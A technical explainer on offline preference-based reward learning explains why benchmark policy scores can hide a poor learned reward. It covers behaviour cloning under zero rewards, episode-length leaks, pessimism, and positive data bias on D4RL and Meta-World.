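# Designing offline benchmarks in which the quality of a learned reward changes the policy

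## Learning a policy from recorded behaviour and preferences

Offline preference-based reward learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, when nobody has written down a numerical goal for it and letting it practise would be slow or dangerous. People, or a program standing in for them, compare pairs of short clips from a store of recorded behaviour and mark which of the two they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these preferences to assign a number to each step of behaviour. A second algorithm then uses those numbers to train a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. This last stage is offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), which uses a fixed set of recordings and no new trials. The first half of the method closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to fit language models to human judgements, but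 researchers have studied the offline version mostly in simulated control and robot manipulation.

Researchers usually judge such a method by running its final policy in the simulator and adding up the true reward, which comes from the environment's own reward function and is hidden from the learner. A high score does not necessarily mean that the reward model was good. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) fitted reward models by five methods on twelve simulated tasks, giving each method 68 preference labels per task, and measured how well each model predicted comparisons it had not seen. The methods differed a great deal. Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, beat one that gauges uncertainty by switching off random units of the network (dropout) by 0.25 in normalised area under the learning curve. The effect size,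 measured by Cohen's d, was 5.23, and statisticians commonly call 0.8 large. Yet the policies trained on these rewards had similar scores, level with the policy trained on the true reward or slightly below it.

This result has more than one possible explanation. Zhou and Biyik's measure of prediction penalises a model for misplaced confidence as well as for getting the order of preference wrong, and misplaced confidence may do little harm to a policy. Alternatively, much of the good behaviour may have come from the recordings themselves. Zhou and Biyik note that offline RL largely ignores the reward when the data consist only of expert demonstrations. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere is often enough for a good score on many standard datasets. The policy score does not separate these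 explanations, and understanding why requires following the reward from the labels to the final evaluation.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each later step discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$. The aim is a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ with the highest expected return:

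$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over starting states, the policy's actions and the environment's transitions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

In the offline preference setting, the learner has a dataset of transitions $(s,a,s')$ without rewards. It has no access to $r$ and cannot act in the environment to collect more data. The transitions can come from any source, such as a random controller, a mixture of policies, or demonstrations of another task. The workshop paper *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) set out an early version of the pipeline, and its main steps have changed little since.

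The first step is to cut the trajectories into short segments and draw pairs of them. Zhou and Biyik used segments of 50 steps, while Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used 25. A labeller then compares the two segments in each pair. In most experiments the labeller is a scripted teacher, a program that picks the segment with the higher true reward. Some scripted teachers imitate human error, such as the one in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, which mislabelled roughly 5 to 15 per cent of pairs. Others allow ties. Choi and colleagues labelled two segments as equal when their summed true rewards differed by less than 12.5, on tasks where a single step earns between 0 and 10.

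The second step fits the reward model $r_\theta$, a neural network with parameters $\theta$, to the labels. The standard link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $R_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\sigma} r_\theta(s,a)$ for the total reward that the model assigns to a segment $\sigma$. The probability that a labeller prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is then

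$$P_\theta(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\sigma_1)}{\exp R_\theta(\sigma_1) + \exp R_\theta(\sigma_2)}$$

In the model, the probability that the labeller chooses the first segment depends only on the difference between the two totals. That probability is about 88 per cent if the first segment's total is higher by 2, and 50 per cent if the totals are equal.

Training adjusts $\theta$ until the observed labels become likely. Let $l = 0$ when the labeller prefers $\sigma_1$, $l = 1$ when the labeller prefers $\sigma_2$, and $l = 0.5$ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled pairs, is

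$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-l)\log P_\theta(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + l \log P_\theta(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\right]$$

In the example with a lead of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the label matches the model's prediction and 2.13 if it doesn't, so training changes the network most where its predictions were confident but wrong.

When two segments have the same length, adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes both totals equally and leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Comparisons between such segments therefore determine how much better one step is than another, but not whether an ordinary step's reward is positive or negative.

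The third step is relabelling, in which the reward model assigns a reward to every transition in the dataset, including the great majority that no labeller saw. In one maze experiment, Shin and colleagues used 15 comparisons to assign rewards to a million transitions. Researchers often rescale these rewards. Choi and colleagues rescaled them so that the lowest in the dataset was 0 and the highest was 1, which sets by convention the constant that the labels did not determine. After relabelling, the dataset has the same format as any other offline RL dataset, and the next algorithm cannot distinguish a learned reward from a true one.

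### Training without trying anything

Many reinforcement learning algorithms work by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. A typical update moves the estimate towards

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The transition $(s,a,s')$ comes from the recordings, but the maximum runs over every action $a'$, including actions that nobody took in $s'$. The network still estimates values for those actions, although no data constrain the estimates. Some will be far too high by accident, and the maximum selects these. An agent that can practise would try the overrated action, see it fail and correct the estimate. Offline, the error remains, and further updates carry it back into the values of earlier states. The resulting policy favours actions whose high estimated values have no support in the data.

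Offline RL algorithms must therefore keep the policy close to the recorded data. Some restrict which actions the policy can choose, and others penalise actions or states that the data do not cover, an approach called pessimism. The table below lists algorithms often used in experiments on reward models. In the table, "advantage" means how much better an action is than the average for its state.

| Algorithm | How it works |
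|---|---|
| AWR (Advantage-Weighted Regression) | Imitates the recorded actions, with exponentially more weight on those of higher advantage |
| BCQ (Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning) | Models which actions the recordings make likely in each state and takes the highest-valued of those, with small adjustments |
| BEAR (Bootstrapping Error Accumulation Reduction) | Constrains the policy to the range of recorded actions, but not to their frequencies |
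| CQL (Conservative Q-Learning) | Lowers the value estimates of actions outside the data while it fits $Q$ |
| IQL (Implicit Q-Learning) | Estimates values from recorded actions alone, leaning towards the better ones, then obtains a policy by the AWR method |
| ATAC (Adversarially Trained Actor Critic) | Improves the policy against a value function that rates it as low as the data allow relative to the recorded behaviour |
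| PSPI (Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration) | Improves the policy against the lowest estimate of its own value that the data allow, with no comparison to the recorded behaviour |
| Decision Transformer | Predicts the next action from past states and actions and a requested return, without a value function |

According to Choi and colleagues, IQL is the default in work on offline preferences. Zhou and Biyik used it for all their policies, while Shin and colleagues relied mainly on AWR. The choice of algorithm affects what an experiment can show about a reward model, because these algorithms constrain the policy to the data in different ways, and the reward can change the policy only as far as the constraint allows.

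In the last step, evaluation, the policy is run in the environment, but only to measure its performance. For example, Choi and colleagues ran 50 test episodes after every 5,000 training updates and averaged the results of the last five policies over six random seeds.

### D4RL and Meta-World

Most papers on offline preference learning test their methods on D4RL, a collection of offline RL datasets that Justin Fu and colleagues released in 2020. In its best-known tasks, simple jointed bodies called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d earn reward for moving forward in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the body falls over, while HalfCheetah episodes run for a fixed time. In the Maze2D tasks, a ball must reach a fixed goal, and the state consists of the ball's position and velocity. The recordings show the ball travelling to a series of random places, so they were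 not collected for the goal on which the policy is scored. In the Franka Kitchen tasks, a robot arm must move a kettle, a microwave, a light switch and cabinets into a required arrangement. The two Flow tasks simulate traffic on a ring road and at a motorway merge.

D4RL provides several datasets for each locomotion task, which differ in the quality of the recorded behaviour. The random dataset comes from an untrained policy, the expert dataset from a fully trained one, and the medium dataset from a policy whose training was stopped part-way. The medium-replay dataset contains the experience stored during training up to that stopping point, so it mixes poor and fair behaviour. The medium-expert dataset combines medium and expert recordings in equal parts. The kitchen datasets differ in how much of the task they demonstrate. The "complete" dataset contains demonstrations of the whole task,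 "partial" contains some full solutions among other material, and "mixed" contains only pieces of the solution.

Raw returns on these tasks have no common scale, and papers usually normalise them. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* is typical:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{score of a random policy}}{\text{score of an expert policy} - \text{score of a random policy}}$$

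That 2025 paper takes the formula from Uni-RLHF, a project that added preference labels to D4RL, some from crowd workers and some from scripted teachers. Other papers set the scale differently. Shin and colleagues, comparing ways to choose queries, assigned 100 to the policy that the same algorithm learns from the true reward on the same data. Their best reward model for HalfCheetah's random dataset scored 113.7 on that scale, but this is far below expert performance, because the true reward produced a raw return of only 11.0 on that dataset, compared with 4,096.0 on the medium one.

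Meta-World, introduced by Tianhe Yu and colleagues in 2020, is a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button, closing a box or pulling a lever. Evaluators usually report the success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task. Researchers generally collect their own offline data for Meta-World, and they name the datasets after the D4RL grades but don't always build them the same way. For example, the medium-expert data of Choi and colleagues include random behaviour and expert demonstrations of different tasks, neither of which is part of D4RL's medium-expert grade.

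### Why the distinction matters for safety

Shin and colleagues count safety among the main advantages of the offline approach, because neither the reward model nor the policy requires physical trial and error during training. A mistaken belief about the reward model could do harm in the same settings where this safety is valuable.

A warehouse robot may be trained on recordings of careful operators who never drove through the pedestrian walkway. An offline algorithm that stays close to those recordings will keep the robot out of the walkway under almost any reward model, even one that would assign the walkway a high reward. Relabelling the recordings does not expose this fault, because they contain no transitions in the walkway for the model to score. An evaluator who sees the robot avoid the walkway may conclude that the reward model has learned the rule against driving there.

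The fault can appear when someone reuses the reward model with recordings from less careful drivers or with an algorithm that explores. The data then no longer keep the robot out of the walkway, and the reward model predicts a higher reward for going in.

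## How a constant reward turns offline learning into imitation

Shin and colleagues derived that advantage-weighted regression (AWR) becomes behaviour cloning, the supervised imitation of recorded actions, when every reward is zero. This explains how a policy such as the warehouse robot's can depend so little on the reward. Other algorithms come close to imitation in different ways. If the constant reward is not zero, the lengths of the recorded episodes can also carry information about which behaviour was good.

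### Advantage-weighted regression without a reward

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, built the algorithm from two supervised learning steps. Let $G_{s,a}$ be the discounted sum of rewards that followed action $a$ in state $s$ in the recording. The first step fits a value function $V(s)$, which estimates the average of these returns over the recorded visits to $s$. The second step trains the policy $\pi$ on the dataset $D$ by maximising

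$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{G_{s,a}-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Without the exponential, this would be the behaviour cloning objective, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The exponential weights each recorded action according to its advantage, $G_{s,a}-V(s)$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the advantage affects the weight. Peng and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ and capped the weights at 20 to keep training stable. An action with an advantage of 0.05 therefore has about 2.7 times the weight of one with zero advantage, and an advantage of 0.15 reaches the cap.

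If every reward is zero, every return is zero, and so are $V(s)$ and every advantage. Each weight is $\exp(0) = 1$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

This is exactly the behaviour cloning objective.

Suppose 100 recordings pass through the same state, 80 turn left and 20 turn right, and turning right earns a return 0.1 higher. The advantages are −0.02 for left and 0.08 for right, which give weights of 0.67 and 4.95. The policy that maximises the objective then turns right 65 per cent of the time. With zero reward, it turns right 20 per cent of the time, as the recordings do. If all 100 recordings turned left, the policy would turn left under either reward, because AWR can only reweight actions in the data.

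A dataset from a single expert is close to this last case. AWR's exponential weights are positive for any reward, even a negated one, so the policy always imitates some weighted mixture of the recorded actions. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, no reward can change what the policy learns there. Real experts vary a little, and a wrong reward may favour their worse actions, but the policy still imitates actions that an expert took. Shin and colleagues conclude that learning a reward is unnecessary for tasks with only expert data.

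This conclusion assumes that imitation works. A cloned policy makes small errors that take it to states the expert never visited, where further errors accumulate. In Shin and colleagues' experiments on the HalfCheetah expert dataset, the reward made little difference to AWR, but its policies were far from expert. They earned raw returns of 467.8 with the true reward and 493.1 with zero reward, while BEAR earned over 10,000 with either.

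The derivation holds even with an imperfectly fitted value function if the algorithm sums returns directly from the recordings, because an error in $V(s)$ multiplies the weight of every action in that state by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. Standard AWR replaces part of each return with the value network's estimates. Errors in these estimates can favour some actions over others until the network outputs zero for every state.

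The result extends to IQL, which trains its policy with the same kind of weights. With zero reward, its value estimates should converge to zero and its weights to one.

### Restricting the policy to recorded actions

BCQ, introduced in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018), has no such weights and trains its generative model of the recorded actions without using the reward. The policy draws $n$ candidate actions from this model, adjusts each by at most $\Phi$, and takes the one with the highest $Q$. It resembles behaviour cloning when there is a single candidate and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as $n$ and $\Phi$ become large.

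When the reward is zero, the correct value of every action is zero, so the candidates tie. Small errors in the Q-network then determine which one is chosen, but every candidate still comes from the generative model. The resulting policy differs slightly from behaviour cloning, because the errors may lead BCQ to repeatedly choose an action that is rare in the data. In the earlier example, it might always turn right. This matters little on expert data, since nearly every candidate is an expert action.

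An experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues shows how much the restriction contributes on expert data. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm without this restriction, on a million expert transitions with the true reward. DDPG soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. BCQ matched the expert on the same kind of data, and behaviour cloning, which uses no reward, performed best.

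The reward became useful when Fujimoto and colleagues made the demonstrations worse. Their dataset of 100,000 transitions came from an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and with added noise otherwise. Behaviour cloning performed poorly on it, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had collected the data, the batch algorithms of the time, which predate CQL and IQL, failed to outperform that policy.

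### Return-conditioned sequence models

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) expressed the requested return as a return-to-go, the undiscounted sum of rewards from each step to the end of the episode. During training, this sum comes from the recorded rewards. At test time, the user supplies a target return, from which the program subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. According to *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), the result is ideally a family of policies, one for each target.

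If every reward is zero, the return-to-go is zero throughout training and the model becomes a behaviour cloning network with a constant extra input. Chen and colleagues tested the model on Atari games with and without the return-to-go. On a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, the return-to-go raised the average score on Breakout from 138.9 to 267.5, but on Qbert the score was 15.4 with it and 17.3 without it.

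Even an informative reward may have little effect on such a model. The model is trained to predict the recorded action, good or bad, and the state alone is often enough to predict it. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) examined attention scores, which determine how much each input contributes to the prediction, and found that most of the attention went to states and little to the return-to-go. The agent's returns also differed greatly from the targets. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) makes the theoretical point that successive values of the return-to-go differ only by the rewards already received, and these rewards add no information for choosing an action once the model has the history of observations and actions.

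Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained Decision Transformers on zero, random and negated rewards. Performance was mostly insensitive to the reward on the D4RL datasets where longer episodes are better, and almost uniform across rewards on 15 Meta-World tasks. They suggest this may be because the model does not explicitly maximise returns. The negated reward is the most demanding test because Li and colleagues took the target return from the top 10 per cent of trajectories according to the rewards in the data. After negation, these are the worst trajectories under the original reward, and a model that followed its target closely would imitate them.

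Sometimes the recordings differ too little in quality for return-to-go to help much. Chen and colleagues ran behaviour cloning on only the best 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data, ranked by true return. On the medium datasets, the best of these selections scored 3.6 points higher than cloning all the data for Walker2d and 2.0 points higher for Hopper, with no improvement for HalfCheetah. On the more varied medium-replay data, Decision Transformer scored 82.7 for Hopper, against 27.6 for behaviour cloning. Return-conditioned models can therefore benefit from reward labels when the recordings differ enough in quality.

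### The leak through episode endings

A constant reward other than zero also reduces AWR to behaviour cloning if every recorded trajectory from a given state has the same remaining length. If the lengths differ, Shin and colleagues point out, the episode endings leak information. With a reward of $c$ at every step, a trajectory of $T$ steps has the return

$$c + \gamma c + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

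With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 1$, a trajectory that ends after 5 steps has a return of about 4.9, and one that ends after 50 steps has a return of about 39.5. If the two are equally common from the same state, the average return is 22.2, so the first action has an advantage of −17.3 in the shorter trajectory and 17.3 in the longer one. With $\beta = 0.05$, AWR gives the first action of the longer trajectory the maximum weight of 20 and the first action of the shorter one a weight of practically zero. Even a reward of 0.001 per step would give the longer trajectory's first action twice the weight of the shorter one's.

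| Reward at every step | Return after 5 steps | Return after 50 steps | What AWR favours | When this helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither | Only if imitation is enough |
| 1 | 4.9 | 39.5 | Longer trajectories | When failure ends the episode |
| −1 | −4.9 | −39.5 | Shorter trajectories | When success ends the episode |

The same leak affects algorithms with a Q function. They count no reward after an episode ends, so with a reward of 1 per step, a transition that ends the episode has a value of 1, while a state from which the episode never ends has a value of 100. The policy therefore learns to avoid ending episodes, and with a reward of −1 per step it learns to end them.

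In Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the body falls over, so a constant positive reward favours staying upright. For tasks that end on success, a constant negative reward can fully describe the goal. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a shortest-path problem in which the true reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches its destination. Shin and colleagues cite Freire and colleagues (2020), who found that a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often enough to imitate a trained policy on standard benchmarks.

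Zero and constant rewards are therefore different tests, because a zero reward removes the effect of trajectory length on the return, while a nonzero constant keeps it. The sign of the constant determines whether long or short trajectories benefit. Shin and colleagues set the constant to each dataset's average reward. On Hopper's random dataset, AWR earned a raw return of 129.8 with this constant, 123.3 with the true reward and only 29.1 with zero. On HalfCheetah's random dataset, where every episode has the same length, the two uninformative rewards produced almost identical returns of −49.4 and −48.3. These are averages over three seeds, but the pattern is consistent with the leak.

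Random rewards can leak information in the same way. Li and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from 0 to 1, which adds about 0.5 to the return per step, so longer trajectories usually have higher returns. Centring the random rewards on zero avoids this effect.

Learned rewards are harder to evaluate on tasks where failure ends the episode. Preference labels leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 fixes that constant, but it also makes the reward at every step non-negative. Even a reward model with random outputs would then favour longer trajectories, and its policy could score well for that reason alone.

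Fixed-length episodes prevent a constant reward from conveying information about the task. Shin and colleagues used them in their CartPole experiments, in which a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it, recording 1,000 random trajectories of exactly 200 steps each. The usual version of the task ends when the pole tips too far, so a constant positive reward is enough to specify balancing. In the modified version, the recording continues even if the pole swings below the track, so episode length doesn't depend on balance.

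Fixed-length episodes fully prevent a constant reward from favouring some behaviours only if the algorithm does not treat the time limit as a real ending. If it does, and the constant reward is positive, a state recorded early in an episode has a higher return than the same state recorded late, because more steps remain. That difference could favour some behaviour if the agent acted differently at the start and end of its episodes.

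To deal with unequal lengths, Li and colleagues instead removed the terminal transitions from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets before training on wrong rewards. This prevents a Q function from learning that future reward ends at a fall. It would not hide trajectory length from an algorithm that sums returns over whole recordings, since a trajectory that loses its last step is almost as long as before. Even without terminal transitions, several of their algorithms still learned good policies from wrong rewards, because pessimism can favour long trajectories even when the reward does not.

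## How pessimism and biased data make wrong rewards work

Imitation cannot explain every good score under a wrong reward. In experiments by Li and colleagues on Hopper's medium dataset, behaviour cloning scored 53.3 and ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward. ATAC scored 94.0 with zero reward and 91.5 with the negated reward, which penalises the hopper for staying upright and moving forward. An algorithm that only imitated the dataset would have scored about as well as behaviour cloning.

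Li and colleagues attribute such results to a combination of two conditions. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough to keep the policy within the data for the whole episode, a tendency they call the "survival instinct". The dataset must also have a positive data bias, meaning that policies that stay within the data do well under the true reward.

### Staying within the data as a hidden constraint

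The simplest example of pessimism is a single choice between several options, each with some recorded rewards. An option tried only twice may have the highest average reward by luck. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, a pessimistic learner computes a lower confidence bound for each option, a value that the true average probably exceeds, and picks the option with the highest bound. Rarely tried options have low bounds, so the learner stays with options that the data cover well.

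In a task with many steps, the algorithm has to apply the same caution to future states. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which Jin, Yang and Wang introduced, works backwards from the last step of the episode. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its update at step $h$ as

$$Q_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right] - b_h(s,a)$$

The first term is the estimated reward, the second is the estimated value of the next state $s'$, and $b_h$ is a penalty that is larger where the data leave the estimate less certain. Through the second term, penalties at later states also lower the estimated values of earlier states.

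The effect can be large even when every reward is zero. Suppose an algorithm with discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a value of −100 to any state where the recordings stop. An action that leads to such a state 50 steps later then has a value of −60.5, while an action that never leads to one has a value of 0. The algorithm picks the second action, although both appear in the data and neither leads to any reward. Behaviour cloning copies actions one step at a time, so it may well pick the first.

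Li and colleagues express this tendency as a constrained optimisation problem. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the training data, which may be wrong, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the data do not cover the action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if they do. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $r$. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le 0$$

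$J_c(\pi)$ is the expected number of steps outside the data, with later steps discounted, so the constraint allows no such steps. The algorithm's own objective need not contain such a constraint. With zero reward, every policy that stays within the data is a solution. With the negated reward, the solution is the worst of these policies under the true reward.

The proof uses the fact that the data contain no information about rewards outside them. Li and colleagues call an algorithm $R$-admissible if its policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, under every reward function that equals $\tilde r$ on the data and takes any values between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. One such function, $\tilde r - \lambda c$, subtracts a large penalty $\lambda$ for each step outside the data. A policy that often left the data would do badly under that function, so an admissible algorithm does not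 produce one. Guaranteeing that the policy leaves the data less often requires a larger $R$.

Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, some with small modifications, are admissible when the sets of states and actions are finite. A more pessimistic setting makes each algorithm admissible for a larger $R$. They give no such proof for IQL, CQL or Decision Transformer, which they also tested.

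### The key and the lava

A five-by-five grid world illustrates the mechanism. The agent starts in a corner, can step forward or turn, and has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key the first time, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action, but the agent can stay at the key without penalty.

Li and colleagues recorded 100 episodes along one optimal route to the key and 400 along one route into the lava. They stopped recording an episode when the agent touched the lava, and their rule would also have cut short any episode that missed the key, so only successful episodes could last the full 20 steps. Behaviour cloning copied the most common action in each state, walked into the lava and earned −1.19. PEVI reached the key with the true, zero, random and negated rewards, and earned the optimal return of 0.92 each time.

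PEVI was pessimistic in two ways here. It applied a penalty of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ to an action that appears $n$ times in the data, where $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism. After the two routes split, this penalty is $0.05\beta$ per step towards the lava and $0.1\beta$ per step towards the key, so on its own it slightly favours the lava. PEVI also gave a very low floor value to any state in which the recordings contain no action. The lava state keeps this value because every recording that reaches it stops there. A completed episode ends with a value of 0, and with zero reward the gap between 0 and the floor is enough to make the agent go to the key.

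The negated reward is a harder case because touching the lava gives a reward of 1 and reaching the key gives −1. When $\beta$ is 0, the floor under this reward is −2. The route to the lava is then worth roughly −1 and the route to the key −0.92, so the agent prefers the key by a narrow margin. A larger $\beta$ lowers the floor and widens the margin. If the floor had been −1, the route to the lava would have been worth about 0 and the agent would have taken it. The result therefore depends on both how pessimistic the algorithm is and which episodes ran to the end.

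### When staying within the data is enough

Li and colleagues measure the bias of a dataset by the worst outcome that the constraint permits. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward $r$, and choose a set of possible wrong rewards. The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for that set if

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi) \le \epsilon + O(\delta)$$

for every reward in the set and every policy $\pi$ that solves the constrained problem to within a tolerance $\delta$. If $\epsilon$ is 0, the bias is infinite, and any policy that solves the constrained problem exactly is optimal under the true reward. The definition refers to both the data and the set of rewards, so the same dataset can be strongly biased for mild errors in the reward and hardly biased for its negation.

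Optimal data can produce positive bias. If the best policy produced every recording, any policy that stays within the data must behave the same way, so $\epsilon$ is 0 for any reward. This supports Shin and colleagues' conjecture that wrong rewards do little harm on expert data because offline RL behaves like imitation learning there. If the recordings come from an imperfect expert that always takes the same action in a given state, $\epsilon$ is no larger than the expert's shortfall.

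The guarantee fails if the expert occasionally makes bad choices at random. Suppose the expert takes a disastrous action 1 per cent of the time. Behaviour cloning would take it about as often, but because the action appears in the data, an algorithm trained on the negated reward could take it every time. Imitation can therefore work on data without a positive bias.

Length bias, where longer recorded trajectories are better, is another source. It arises when someone stops a recording as the behaviour goes wrong, or when the body falls over and the episode ends. In tasks with a fixed time limit, data has this bias if every full-length recording is nearly optimal, however bad the shorter ones are. The grid-world data could therefore have a strong positive bias even though 80 per cent of the episodes failed.

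Finally, the reward in the data may rank policies in the same order as the true reward. This happens if $\tilde r$ equals $r$ plus $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $h$ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel over a trajectory, except for one that depends on the starting state, so they change every policy's return by the same amount. Li and colleagues show that $\epsilon$ is at most $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$ if $\tilde r$ differs from such a reward by at most $\epsilon_1$ at each step in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of 0.01 per step, the bound is 2, while returns can reach 100.

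This bound does not depend on how accurate the reward is outside the data. A reward model like the one in the warehouse example can therefore be badly wrong about the pedestrian walkway and still produce a good policy from careful recordings. The result may also help explain why Zhou and Biyik obtained similar policy scores from reward models of different quality. They describe the weak relationship between prediction and policy performance as known from earlier work and leave its study to future research. Their reward models may have differed mainly in ways that did not change the ranking of policies within the data, although their experiment did not test this.

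The main theorem combines pessimism with positive data bias. Its assumptions are these:

- The rewards in the data lie between −1 and 1.
- The data cover every state and action that the best policy visits.
- The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for the rewards in question.
- The algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic, in the sense of admissibility.
- A policy cannot gain a large amount of $\tilde r$ by leaving the data only very slightly.

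The learned policy's true return then falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon$ plus a small term, with high probability, and the policy rarely leaves the data. The small term shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The last assumption always holds when episodes have a fixed maximum length. The theorem does not account for how hard it is to find a good policy with a neural network, a limitation Li and colleagues acknowledge.

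Offline RL has been described as "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) draws a related distinction by splitting a bound on the performance gap into a term fixed by the offline data and a term that depends on the reward labels. Better labels can reduce only the second term and, according to that analysis, help most on the states that the best policy visits.

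### Locomotion tasks

Li and colleagues tested ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer on 15 D4RL datasets, covering five grades of data for each of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They compared the true reward with zero, random and negated rewards. The study took about 16,000 training runs, including the manipulation and safety experiments described below. Each final score is an average over ten random seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed.

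About 6,600 of the runs served only to choose settings. For every algorithm except Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings that affect pessimism on each dataset and reward, and kept the one whose policies performed best on the real task. The scores under wrong rewards therefore benefited from some information about the task that a user without the true reward would not have. With the negated reward, ATAC did best at its most pessimistic setting on 11 of the 15 datasets, compared with four for the true reward. This fits the theory, since a misleading reward needs a stronger constraint.

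Li and colleagues removed terminal transitions from Hopper and Walker2d in the runs with wrong rewards, which also complicates the comparison. Had they kept these transitions, an algorithm would have treated a fall as a state it could stay in forever, and so as a way of remaining within the data. They kept the transitions in the main runs with the true reward, but also ran four of the algorithms with the true reward and the transitions removed. The table below shows the four algorithms' normalised scores on three datasets. Behaviour cloning scored 53.3 on Hopper medium, 26.7 on Hopper medium-replay and 67.9 on HalfCheetah medium-expert.

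| Dataset | Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| | Decision Transformer | 62.4 | – | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
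| | PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| | CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| | Decision Transformer | 84.0 | – | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| | PSPI | 86.7 | – | 52.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 |
| | IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| | CQL | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| | Decision Transformer | 78.8 | – | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |

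Hopper medium has a strong length bias. The recorded hopper stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of 1,000, and its score was almost proportional to how long it stayed up. ATAC's policies stayed up for at least 997 steps on average with each wrong reward. The recordings come from a controller that hops forward, so a policy that stays close to the recorded behavior also has to move forward. With zero reward, ATAC still beats its own true-reward policy in the fairer comparison, but its lead shrinks from 9.2 to 5.9 points.

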